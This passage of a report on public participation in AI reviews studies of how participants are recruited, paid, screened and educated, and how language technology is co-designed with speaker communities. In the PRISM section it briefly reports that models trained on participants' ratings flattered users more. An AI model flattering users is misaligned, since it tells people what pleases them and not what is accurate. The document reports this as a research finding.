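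A project can reduce its dependence on any one gatekeeper by approaching several organisations that disagree, and by reserving some places for people who belong to none of them. It can ask each organisation how it chose its representatives and who has recently left. Separate meetings help when some people would not speak freely in front of others, such as young women in front of elders. Petti and colleagues recommend working with local researchers and speakers of local languages, and allowing plenty of time to build relationships before the project begins. Masakhane, the network behind Nekoto and colleagues' African translation project, found contributors through meetups, universities, a local machine learning school, Twitter and the press. These channels suited a project that needed people to build datasets and run experiments, but they would reach few farmers who might one day depend on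 the translations.

### Users and volunteers

Users are the easiest people for a company to find. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with its chatbot, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but size doesn't correct for who was invited. As the company points out, these were active users who had already found the product worth using. In Anthropic's American survey, 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of people who didn't use AI at all.

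Users can describe what happens when they use a product. Researchers can study this by collecting records of real conversations or by recruiting people and giving them tasks. Dai reports a talk by Serina Chang on the trade-off between the two methods. Records show people with real problems, but not why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. Researchers can find this out in a controlled study, but the situation is artificial. Suppose a patient pastes a hospital letter into a translator, which gets a dose wrong. The record would show the error but not whether the patient took that dose. A study could test whether participants understood the dose, but they would be reading about somebody else's illness and would probably be in a hurry to finish.

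Some users report their experiences without being asked. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support, or becoming emotionally attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers' method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. The company later reported that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, which might not have worried anyone who looked only at overall use.

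Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and people post what they find new or upsetting. Posts on the forum were therefore good evidence that a problem existed and was attracting more attention, but poor evidence of how many people had it.

A developer can also set up a formal way for people to complain. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting anyone who interacts with an AI system report an experience that seems problematic, and combining the reports over time. Unlike in most studies, the people affected choose the topic. Suppose speakers of a dialect are 1 per cent of a platform's users but send 20 per cent of the complaints about deleted posts. The platform's filter may be treating them badly, or a popular account may have told its followers about the complaint form. Either way, engineers have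 good reason to test the filter on that dialect.

Open reporting misses people who don't know that software was involved, such as a patient whose doctor's notes contain a model's mistake. It also favours people who have free time, confidence and a command of the language on the form. Open meetings favour similar people, and a well-organised minority can fill the room. Volunteers can raise issues, but counting their responses as votes would favour whichever group mobilised the most people.

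### PRISM and its successors

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to recruit widely for the human ratings that train chatbots. The researchers enlisted 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In late 2023 the participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots on topics they chose, though the researchers asked for two about personal values and two about something controversial. Participants saw answers from up to four of 21 models at a time and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, all linked to the profile of the person who gave them, so other researchers can check how far a result depends on who answered.

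To get both depth and breadth, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, recruited 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They also ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere so that the countries with the most Prolific members wouldn't dominate the sample. The smaller studies averaged about 27 people each, too few to draw strong conclusions about any one country. All 1,500 participants spoke English, more than 65 per cent were white, and over 40 per cent came from the United Kingdom or the United States.

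Kirk and colleagues used the data to test what happens when one group chooses a chatbot for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the British and American samples, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and checked how the wider sample had rated that model. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that other people disliked. All-male panels tended to choose worse for everyone else. In one comparison, the choices of all-white panels of 100 suited the population on average at least as well as those of representative panels of 100, but left non-white people worse off. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite among four, so better recruitment would not have produced one chatbot that suited everybody.

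In September 2025 some of the same researchers invited the 1,500 participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries returned (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). In 2023, 19.4 per cent of those who returned had never used a language model and 5.3 per cent used one daily. Two years later the figures were 2.1 and 32.3 per cent. The panel had almost no non-users left, so a project that wants to hear from non-users has to keep recruiting them. However, 92 per cent of the returning participants agreed that their 2023 statement of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

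Participants' ratings helped to train models that they liked better than an ordinary one. Most of the gain came from pooling everyone's ratings, and tailoring a model to each person added little. But the trained models also flattered people more, and participants rated flattering answers higher. Recruiting a wide range of people doesn't correct for this preference, because nearly everyone shares it.

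Almost two-thirds of the original group did not return for *PRISM-X*, and those who drop out of a study may differ from those who stay. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 of 149 participants answered a survey a year after the original study. Of the 35 who didn't, 74 per cent had reported a mental health condition at the start, compared with 47 per cent of those who did. The people who didn't respond may be the ones whose answers matter most for research on harmful chatbot use.

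*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, covered fewer countries than PRISM but studied them more thoroughly. The researchers hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons between chatbot answers. About two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English, compared with 1 per cent in PRISM, and the typical participant held 26 conversations, up from 6 in PRISM.

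The same researchers found that recruiting varied participants is not enough if the answers they choose between are too similar. When someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, some people prefer an answer that draws on religious faith and others a secular one. If every answer is secular, a devout participant can only choose the least bad. The team tested 21 models on everyday requests. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a model's four answers included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security ahead of self-expression. Training on PRISM's answers could not teach a model such preferences, however varied the people rating them. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" worked much better.

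Agarwal and colleagues avoided recruitment almost entirely. They took existing answers from large face-to-face surveys of values, selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the population by age, sex and education, and had language models turn the answers into about 500,000 invented dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected response. This draws on people whom an online platform would never reach. But nobody asked them how a chatbot should behave, so the dataset records their values without giving them a part in the decision. When the researchers wanted living people to check the results, they went back to Prolific, which had too few members in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. (Simulating the missing people is no substitute yet, since simulated users in *PRISM-X* predicted individual choices poorly.)

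A survey can cover many countries but include few people from each. In August 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy, an average of 16 people per country. If each country's respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for that country would be about 25 percentage points.

### Pay, language and access

Low pay affects who takes part. According to Dai, a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states. That will deter people with better-paid work or expensive childcare, while $10 may be a substantial sum for someone in a poorer country. The workshop's participants couldn't say how this affects results. PRISM paid £9 an hour and *PRISM-X* £12, both below the main British minimum wage at the time, which doesn't cover study volunteers. At £9 an hour for an average of 70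 minutes, the 1,500 PRISM participants would have earned about £16,000 in total. Kirk and colleagues themselves call this kind of participation thin, because the people whose feedback improves a model don't usually share the profits.

Zhang and colleagues paid much more, from $28 to $90 an hour, but the rate depended on country and education. Paying by local wages lets a project pay more people and avoids offering sums so large that people feel unable to refuse. But with varying rates, two people may receive very different amounts for the same judgement, which is hard to justify when the project wants their opinions rather than their qualifications. Whatever the rate, a fair budget covers preparation, travel and childcare as well as the meeting, and pays organisations for the time their staff spend finding participants. Some disabled people would lose benefits if they accepted a fee, so organisers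 should ask before they pay.

An English-only study outside the English-speaking world favors people with more education and foreign contacts. Translation helps, but it still leaves out people who read none of the languages offered. Zhang and colleagues offered their survey to Indians in Hindi and English, which excluded anyone who read only Tamil. People who can't read need an interviewer or voice messages.

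Common research tools also deter some disabled people from taking part. Participants in *PRISM-X* talked to four chatbots at once in a four-panel window, which would be laborious with a screen reader. Sliders are difficult for people with a tremor. Attention checks, meant to remove careless participants, can also remove people who read slowly or have trouble concentrating. If only fluent speakers can complete a study of a speech recogniser, researchers will not learn from it that the recogniser fails for people who stammer. Organisers can offer sign language interpreters, captions, plain-language documents, longer deadlines and the option of taking part by phone, and they should test these arrangements with disabled people before recruitment starts.

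Small groups also receive more requests per person. If a language has 2,000 adult speakers and ten projects a year each want 100 of them, there are 1,000 places to fill, one for every two adults. In practice, most will go to the same few dozen people who speak English and answer email. These people do unpaid work as translators and go-betweens, and over time outsiders may mistake their opinions for the whole community's. Annotators who label hate speech against their own group also have to read it for hours.

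Researchers can ask less of communities by using what people have already said. Petti and colleagues advise checking for existing datasets and local projects before starting a new project. Reuse needs permission, however, since someone who agreed to help build a dictionary hasn't agreed to help train a chatbot. *PRISM-X* asked returning participants for consent to link their new answers to their old ones. Petti and colleagues also urge researchers to accept a community's decision if it doesn't want the technology.

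## What participants and developers need to learn first

In a 2023 experiment, about a thousand Americans wrote principles for a chatbot. The researchers first screened out people who hadn't been following the news about AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pilot without this screen produced poor data, including spam, even though the researchers tried other ways of educating participants. So they asked candidates which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and which kinds of news article they had read in the last four months. They invited only people who ticked generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images) on both lists.

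### Whom the screening questions excluded

The screen excluded anyone who had heard of ChatGPT but not talked about it that month, and anyone who used it at work every day but never read about it. It would also have excluded many people whom a chatbot affects without their knowledge. The researchers assumed that the screen wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had at least heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of it wasn't enough to pass. The final sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, which makes it look more representative than it was.

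Unfamiliarity with AI may not have been the main cause of the bad data. In pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope rules, so the team added 21 examples. The team also required people to vote on 30 statements before writing their own, which reduced nonsense submissions. Some of the spam may have come from people rushing through a paid survey, and anyone who rushed through the screening questions would probably have failed them, however much they knew about AI. Huang and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed.

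For communities with little exposure to generative AI, the researchers now recommend teaching participants more about what the systems can and can't do, giving them more time to deliberate, and adapting the wording to local language and norms. They also think they could have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour, which might have made much of the screening unnecessary. A person who has never heard of ChatGPT can read two answers to a question about vaccines, one that sets out the evidence and one that declines to take a side, and say which is "impartial".

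Sitra, a Finnish public fund, took the opposite approach in an online discussion on AI in public services. The discussion opened with the words "Everyone has the right to take part", according to Sitra's *Summary*. Stray contributions were less of a problem for Sitra because it was passing the results to officials, not training a model on them.

### What each task requires

Describing a harm takes the least preparation. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in the United States with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino participants aged 18 to 24. The participants needed only their own experience, and no technical knowledge, to explain that chatbots gave generic advice, which treated parental pressure, the stigma of mental illness or the experience of immigration as a typical young person's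 individual problem. They then designed a remedy in which the chatbot would begin by asking about things like ethnicity and household, but they rarely discussed what such disclosure would mean for their privacy. To choose this remedy, they also needed to know where their answers would go.

Annotators who rank two chatbot answers have to understand both and be able to check any facts in them. Otherwise they will rank a clear but wrong explanation of a benefit rule above a clumsy but correct one. They should also know what the developer will do with their rankings, and should have a "can't judge" button so that their guesses don't become training data. Since the participants in PRISM rated flattering answers higher, a short warning about flattery might help too, though people may still prefer it.

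To choose a metric, participants need to see which mistakes it treats as equal. Developers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate,

(*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*,

where *S* is the number of words it replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the speaker actually said. Suppose a pharmacist dictates "Do not take with alcohol" and the recogniser drops "not". The error rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. If the pharmacist dictates "Um, take it with food" and the recogniser drops "um", the rate is also 20 per cent. A patient who sees this pair of sentences can explain why the metric is unsuitable for medical instructions, without knowing anything about how the recogniser works. A handful of such pairs would probably prepare people better than a lecture on neural networks.

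A community deciding whether to license its recordings needs to know who will hold copies, what they may do with them and whether they may pass them on. It also needs to know that deleting a recording from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Mistakes in negotiating data rights are hard to undo, and the developer will have a lawyer, so the community should have an adviser whom the developer didn't choose.

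Overseeing a project requires the widest range of knowledge. An oversight board has to read the budget, compare this year's error rates with last year's, notice when a record is missing and know when to call in an auditor. Its members can divide this work or hire help. Since the minimum level of knowledge applies to the board as a whole, the board can include someone who knows the community well but has never used a chatbot.

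### What AI literacy frameworks teach

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills needed to understand, judge and use AI systems and to take part in decisions about them. Much of the literature leaves out taking part in decisions. Duri Long and Brian Magerko's 2020 paper *What Is AI Literacy?*, a common starting point, defines it as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it in different settings. A person could have all of these competencies without knowing how to influence what a company builds.

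Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, looked for this missing part in four newer frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four concentrate on operating AI tools, checking their output and using them responsibly. They differ in ambition. UNESCO's describes students as "co-creators", the European one aims to make learners "ethical stewards" of AI, and Penn State's covers equity, labour and democracy. But Lund and Teel found that none of the four substantially covers the politics of training data or how people can take part in governing AI.

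They argue that such frameworks train consumers. Their alternative has three parts: using AI for one's own purposes, questioning the assumptions behind its answers, and "participatory governance". Participatory governance includes knowing who regulates AI, responding to public consultations, organising at work, and helping to govern a community's data. They stress that technical skill is separate, since an expert programmer may never question the systems they use, while someone with modest skills may ask whose knowledge a chatbot leaves out.

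Lund and Teel's criticism of the frameworks seems fair, but their explanation for the gap is weaker. They attribute it to the interests of the institutions that write literacy curricula, which they say are typically the same ones that create AI systems. That description doesn't fit a labour ministry, a university and three intergovernmental bodies. A simpler explanation is that the frameworks are for pupils and workers, who mostly need to use the tools. Lund and Teel's own proposal is a theory, without lessons or tests. A future member of an oversight board would still have to learn elsewhere how to read an evaluation report, ask for a missing record and tell whether the answer is evasive.

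### We Are AI

One public course tries to teach some of this to people with no background in mathematics, programming or AI. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes five 90-minute sessions in which a small group learns together without a teacher. One or two facilitators, who needn't be experts, run the meetings from prepared materials. Each session has a warm-up, a video of about ten minutes, and then exercises and discussion, with no homework. Each also has a comic book, available in English, Spanish and Ukrainian.

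In the first session, participants write a recipe for chicken noodle soup and discuss whose is best. They find that the answer depends on whether they ask a chef, a café owner or a parent, and on whether they care most about taste, effort or nutrition. In later sessions, they apply the same idea to software. They consider which mistakes a fraud detector should avoid, work through the ethics of a self-driving car, and try out a discriminatory hiring system at an invented company. The last case is a child protection agency that uses software to estimate which children are in danger.

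The course began in 2021 with librarians at a public library in Queens, New York. New York University then ran it for 15 librarians and other staff in the summer of 2023, and for 26 at its Abu Dhabi campus that autumn. Participants' average rating of their own understanding, out of 10, rose from 4.08 before the course to 6.33 after it in the summer group, and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the autumn group. Two of the summer participants ran the autumn course, which is good evidence that the course can spread without experts.

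The evidence of learning is weaker. Only 30 people completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and most participants still called their understanding of algorithms fuzzy or moderate. Librarians are also unusually good at finding and judging information, so the results may not apply to other people. Participants noticed that the course didn't cover generative AI, and they wanted concrete ways to act on what they had learned. Stoyanovich and colleagues plan to add a module on chatbots and propose another on how ordinary citizens can get involved.

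Self-ratings can also mislead. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote down their thoughts about a policy before discussing it, while a control group did not. Those who admitted to a gap in their knowledge later rated their understanding of the policy at about 4.2 on average, compared with 4.9 in the control group. Those who admitted no gap rated theirs at about 5. The people who admitted gaps may have known less. But a good course may also show people how much they don't know, and they could then leave rating their understanding lower than when they arrived.

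### Measured learning in deliberative forums

Knowledge tests avoid this problem, and some deliberative polls include them. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issue and answers the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

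In November 2025, Meta and Stanford University held such a forum on AI glasses, which can film and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 Americans took part. They received written briefings and videos, talked in small groups by video call and questioned panels of competing experts. Before the event they could also use a chatbot that answered only from the briefing, and 56.5 per cent did. The percentages who answered each knowledge question correctly were as follows.

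| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51.2 | 78.7 |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| What a "hallucination" is (a false statement that a model presents as fact) | 38.4 | 55.0 |
| How AI models learn | 40.0 | 47.2 |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0 | 13.4 |

Participants learned the vocabulary well but learned very little about how the technology works. The last score is lower than random guessing among four options would give, so that question may have been confusing. The table also compares participants' scores only with their own earlier scores, so part of the gain could come from seeing the same questions twice.

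Participants need the missing knowledge for some of the forum's topics but not for others. People can decide whether a stranger's glasses should film them without knowing how a model learns. But the forum also asked whether they would share personal data, including financial data, for AI research, which is harder to judge without knowing what data the models use. Meanwhile, participants became more willing to give an opinion. For example, the share with no answer on whether glasses should always be watching and decide for themselves what to record fell from 13.3 to 3.9 per cent. A forum could test participants on the knowledge its agenda requires, then spend more time on whatever they still get wrong or leave out the questions they aren't yet equipped to answer.

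A Norwegian poll had a stronger design but a weaker measure of knowledge. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked citizens about three uses of AI in government: settling refugees, granting parole, and choosing which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work. None of these is a language technology, and the events took place in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives results for 118 people who deliberated and 89 controls. On a five-point scale, the deliberators' rating of their own knowledge of AI improved by 0.39 points and the controls' by 0.01. Because the controls' ratings hardly changed, the event probably caused the deliberators' improvement, but the ratings measure only how much people thought they knew.

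The organisers had drawn 24,001 people at random and recruited fewer than 1 per cent of them. Of those who took part, 61 per cent had higher education, compared with about 37 per cent of everyone drawn. So even without an entry requirement, an event that involved a day of study disproportionately attracted people used to studying.

### Who writes the briefing

The Norwegian deliberators' support for AI also rose by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale for each of the three uses, while the controls' support barely changed. Arnesen and colleagues connect the increase with what participants learned about the cases. It could also have come from the briefing or the experts, since everyone who deliberated received the same package of reading, discussion and expert answers.

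Attitudes moved the same way in three forums on AI that Meta held with Stanford between 2023 and 2025. The share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten national groups, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. But participants in the 2025 forum became more wary of AI glasses in important respects, even though Meta sells them and might have used the forums to promote them. Afterwards, 72.7 per cent opposed glasses that constantly monitor their surroundings and automatically select what to record, up from 54.7 per cent. Opposition to having no rules for their use in public rose from 47.9 to 64.5 per cent.

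But organisers can steer a group by the options they offer as well as by the facts they present. Participants considered whether individuals, companies, governments or the AI itself should decide how people use the glasses in public, or whether there should be no rules, but none of the proposals was a ban. A briefing can be accurate and treat every listed option fairly, yet omit the one that some participants would have preferred.

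Even researchers with nothing to sell can influence participants when they explain the technology. In *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) describe two workshops they ran for members of the public, with eight and six participants. They found that people had no common understanding of "agent" or even "artificial intelligence", so they began with a short introduction. They admit that they weren't objective, as a team from a computer science department, and that their choice of examples may have nudged participants. Skipping the introduction wouldn't have made the workshops neutral, because people would have relied on whatever they had picked up from the news.

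The usual safeguard is a panel that checks the briefing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) with 503 people in the United States and India, involving companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Academics and non-profit organisations vetted the materials for balance and accuracy. Some of them also served as experts in the live sessions, and the advisory committee for the glasses forum likewise supplied many of its experts. Using the same people is convenient but weakens the check, because if they overlook something in the briefing, they may overlook it again when they answer questions. It would be safer to include some experts who had no part in the briefing, and to give the product's likely opponents a page of their own.

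Organisers can publish the briefing so that outsiders can judge it, as the lab did for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in 2025. They could also test for steering directly by having two panels write separate briefings, giving each to a random half of the participants and comparing the results. If support for a proposal differs widely between the halves, the organisers shouldn't present either figure as the public's informed opinion.

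An easier precaution is to ask people what they think before telling them anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, did this with 15 American educators who help pupils explore careers, asking for their ideas before showing them a video of what AI might do. The researchers tracked when each idea appeared, so they could tell an educator's original concern from a reaction to the video.

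### Learning without an entry test

Any knowledge requirement will exclude some of the people a technology affects, probably those with the least schooling and free time. Officials in southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until federal law stopped them in the 1960s. Screening participants for a chatbot study is far less serious, but it has a similar weakness, because the people who set the test decide what counts as knowledge and tend to choose the kind they have. For example, most engineers would fail a screening test for a study of a dialect if its speakers wrote the questions.

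Yet having no preparation can also exclude people. Someone who doesn't follow the discussion will stay silent or agree with whoever sounds confident. It is usually better to admit people first and then teach them what the task requires.

Much of this teaching can happen through the work itself, as it did when UTOPIA's graphic workers tried out a wooden mouse. In the main part of Chen and colleagues' sessions, educators arranged AI functions on a digital whiteboard. They specified when the system could draw a conclusion about a pupil, whether it should keep that conclusion, who could see it and when a person should step in. They did this in under an hour without describing any technical architecture, though some found it hard to think of a general-purpose chatbot as a set of separate functions. The sessions could be this short because the researchers had already held 15 preparatory ones to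 refine the materials. This preparation shifted much of the effort of bridging the gap from the participants to the researchers, who were paid for that work.

Paying people to learn adds to a project's budget. *We Are AI* takes seven and a half hours. At the £12 an hour that *PRISM-X* paid, that comes to £90 a person, or £9,000 for a hundred people, before they make any decisions. If a project pays only for the meeting, the participants who know least will have to do the most unpaid work to prepare for it.

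Interpreters need preparation too. "Training", "model" and "token" all have everyday meanings, and an interpreter who renders "training" as schooling may lead people to think that someone teaches the chatbot lesson by lesson. It would help if interpreters and a few participants agreed on a glossary beforehand. When an interpreter speaks after each speaker rather than at the same time, a 90-minute session covers about half as much, so organisers have to schedule more sessions.

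Software could make some of this cheaper, but it may discourage people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read descriptions of deliberation tasks that either a person or an AI would run. They were less willing to take part if an AI would run the task. At the forum on glasses, where an AI-assisted platform managed the speaking queue and encouraged quiet people to talk, more than 90 per cent agreed that everyone had the opportunity to participate. But 20 per cent also agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. It seems wise for a forum about AI to offer a human facilitator to anyone who wants one, since the people who distrust the technology most are among those whose views are most needed.

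### What developers need to learn

In mutual learning, developers also have to learn, starting with the language. English "you" can be *tu* or *vous* in French, and translation software that addresses an elderly patient as *tu* may insult them. Turkish *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so translating it into English often requires a guess. A developer who speaks only English may not realise that these choices exist, and so may not ask anyone how to make them.

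History affects what people are willing to say. Schools in Wales and in the Sámi areas of Norway once punished or shamed children for speaking their own language. Older speakers who remember this may insist that they speak it badly, or may not want an official-looking stranger to record them. If the project's transcription rules then "correct" their dialect to a standard spelling, the project repeats what the schools did. A developer who doesn't know this history might mistake their refusals for a lack of interest in technology.

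Developers also have to learn local and professional norms. The young adults in Jeon and colleagues' workshop could explain why advice to stand up to one's parents might not suit their families. The educators in Chen and colleagues' study objected to systems that give too much weight to a pupil's developing interests. Teachers know that a 13-year-old who is enthusiastic about welding for a week may soon lose interest, but an engineer might treat that enthusiasm as useful data for recommendations.

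The forum on glasses tested what participants knew about AI, but not what the company's engineers had learned about participants. An easy way to test engineers would be to show them 50 posts before they meet a dialect's speakers and ask them to predict how many of ten speakers would find each post abusive. They could then do the same with new posts after the meetings. Predicting the split would also remind them that speakers disagree. If their predictions didn't improve, the meetings would have taught them little about how the speakers judge abuse.

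Universities could start this earlier. Stoyanovich and colleagues describe a semester-long course in Responsible Data Science at New York University, which covers fairness in algorithms, data protection, and how to make a system's decisions understandable. Students work through case studies and exercises with open datasets and software, so they practise ethics as part of technical work. This is likely to be more useful to a future engineer than a separate lecture on moral theory. But such courses reach only the few students at the universities that offer them, and this one covers data in general rather than language technology.

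Students of language technology also need to work with speakers, because the people who wrote the text in an open dataset aren't there to explain it. A student can calculate that a filter removes more posts in one dialect than in another, but can't tell from the numbers whether the annotators misread the posts. A course could pay a few speakers to relabel a sample with the students. The students would then rewrite the annotation guidelines and justify each change. To avoid overburdening a small community, one class could do this and, with the speakers' permission, share the results with other classes.

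European law requires some training for people already working in the industry. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally obliged organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final compromise kept a weaker duty, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

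The Act's definition of AI literacy, as adopted in 2024, includes the people a system affects, but the duty in Article 4 doesn't extend to them. Under Article 4, a hospital that translates its letters with AI has to support training for the clerks who run the software but doesn't have to teach the patients anything.

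## Setting goals and building a tool with a language community

Developers of translators or speech recognisers for small languages often approach speakers with a product already in mind. Under COACT, a roadmap by Petti and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, developers choose the product later and share decisions with speakers at every stage of the project: planning, fieldwork, development, deployment and maintenance. Petti and colleagues compiled the roadmap from research published in English and have not yet tested it with a community, so it is more useful as a list of decisions than as a proven method.

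### Planning around a need

During planning, the community mainly decides which problem, if any, deserves the effort. Developers find out which tools and datasets already exist, who else has an interest in the language and whose permission they need. In *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) interviewed 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All of them stressed that a project must start with a community's need, and that outsiders can recognise that need only through long relationships. Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, so this is mainly what experienced outsiders have learned. Cooper and colleagues suggest demonstrating existing tools at community events and asking how people could adapt them, though it is probably best to ask people what they want first.

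Planning typically fails when people choose a tool before they have identified the problem. Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021), in *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing*, illustrate this with a fictional case based on situations they knew. A Romanian village of about 600 people is starting a community radio station, but its licence requires it to broadcast 24 hours a day and the volunteers can't fill the time. A researcher proposes using GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write the missing programmes. The model can't handle the residents' Ukrainian dialect, and its output contains prejudices against them. If the researcher had started with the licence requirement, the station might have repeated programmes at night or asked for an exemption, without needing a language model.

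### Bird's argument against treating languages as data

In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Steven Bird (2020) argues that many projects with Indigenous languages go wrong even earlier, when researchers start to think of the language as data. He includes his own work in the criticism, having spent years on recording apps and digital archives for endangered languages before he went to live in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia.

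The usual argument for collecting data is that linguists can record a language that is losing speakers, technologists can train software on the recordings, and the software can help people revive the language. Bird replies that after 25 years there is scant evidence that documentation has done much to save languages. Languages decline largely because of oppression, as when Australian schools punished children for speaking them, and recordings don't undo that. The plan also limits speakers to supplying material. Outsiders decide what the language is for and take control of it from the people with authority over it, which Bird sees as repeating colonial practice.

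One of his examples is a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings of a language with translations. The scientist had no use for the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of the language's sounds, because the research task was set up as if nobody knew anything about the language. In reality, there is always at least a word list, and often speakers to ask. In another example, developers want transcripts to include every hesitation and mistake, but speakers may dislike seeing their errors preserved and prefer to leave a polished version for others.

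Bird's comparison concerns who makes the decisions, since recording a willing speaker is not as bad as punishing a child. He complains that researchers rarely test whether technology helps a language survive, but this also means that nobody has shown that it can't. Some communities want recordings for their own reasons, and the model of language survival he recommends counts a well-archived language as one of four sustainable outcomes. His argument is therefore strongest against projects that justify collecting data by promising to save the language, and weaker where speakers have asked for an archive.

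Bird proposes that researchers begin with "yarning", unhurried conversation about families, the place and the language, and ask what people are already motivated to do so that technology can support it. Many Indigenous people already deal with clinics or employers in a "vehicular" language such as Australian Kriol, a creole with largely English-based vocabulary, so a speech recogniser for Kriol may help them more than one for an ancestral language. For the ancestral language, developers could make old recordings easier to find or help learners create their own. An app that only lets people do what they can already do in English gives them little reason to use the ancestral language. When Bird asked two friends about their hopes for their language, they talked about passing on knowledge to children.

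Besides measuring error rates, he would also judge projects by how much of the funding went to Indigenous participants, which products reached the community, whether people there could maintain them, and what the participants thought of the project.

### Principles for working with a community

Caselli and colleagues quote Bird's criticism, call for a shift from "language as data" to "language as people", and offer nine principles. Design involves conflict as well as consensus, it is never really finished, and a community may take shape during a project. Developers should remember that data come from people, should not mistake scraping text from the web for involving its authors, and should build tools that users can keep adapting. Researchers should value the text a system produces for what it lets people do, accept that a community may refuse to work with them, and balance their own goals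 with those of funders and local people.

If a community forms during a project, people who dislike the project may never join, and those who do will look unanimous. To learn whether a community objects, researchers have to ask people who stayed away.

Caselli and colleagues searched the field's main archive in April 2021 for papers containing the word "community", to see how often researchers worked with communities. Of the 100 papers they found, nine described some engagement with speakers, and none gave speakers a direct part in the design. The nine don't include Masakhane's 2020 paper on African translation, so the search missed at least one project. In *Participatory Design for Positive Impact*, Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues (2025) compared the principles with what happened in three projects, and they recommend that researchers use such principles as guides and adapt them to each community.

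Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, argue that language communities should lead the work, not just participate in design, and should decide whether and how technology uses their languages. Part of their case comes from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups. In most studies of English, men say "walkin'" for "walking" more often than women do. But in one study in the Appalachian part of West Virginia, women did so more often, and they were more confident in their regional dialect. An outsider who applied the general rule there would misjudge who speaks the dialect and how they feel about it.

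Markl and colleagues also argue that software usually assumes a standard written language and speakers who use one language at a time. But many people mix languages in a sentence, and some languages have no agreed spelling. A developer who picks one variety as the standard raises its status. That is a political decision, and the developer still has to make it however much data they have. Markl and colleagues concede that working this way is slow and uncomfortable, and that their proposal is an ideal. Speakers are experts in their language but may know nothing about training a model, so a project they lead still needs engineers. It also needs speakers with a good deal of free time.

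### Deciding whether to build anything

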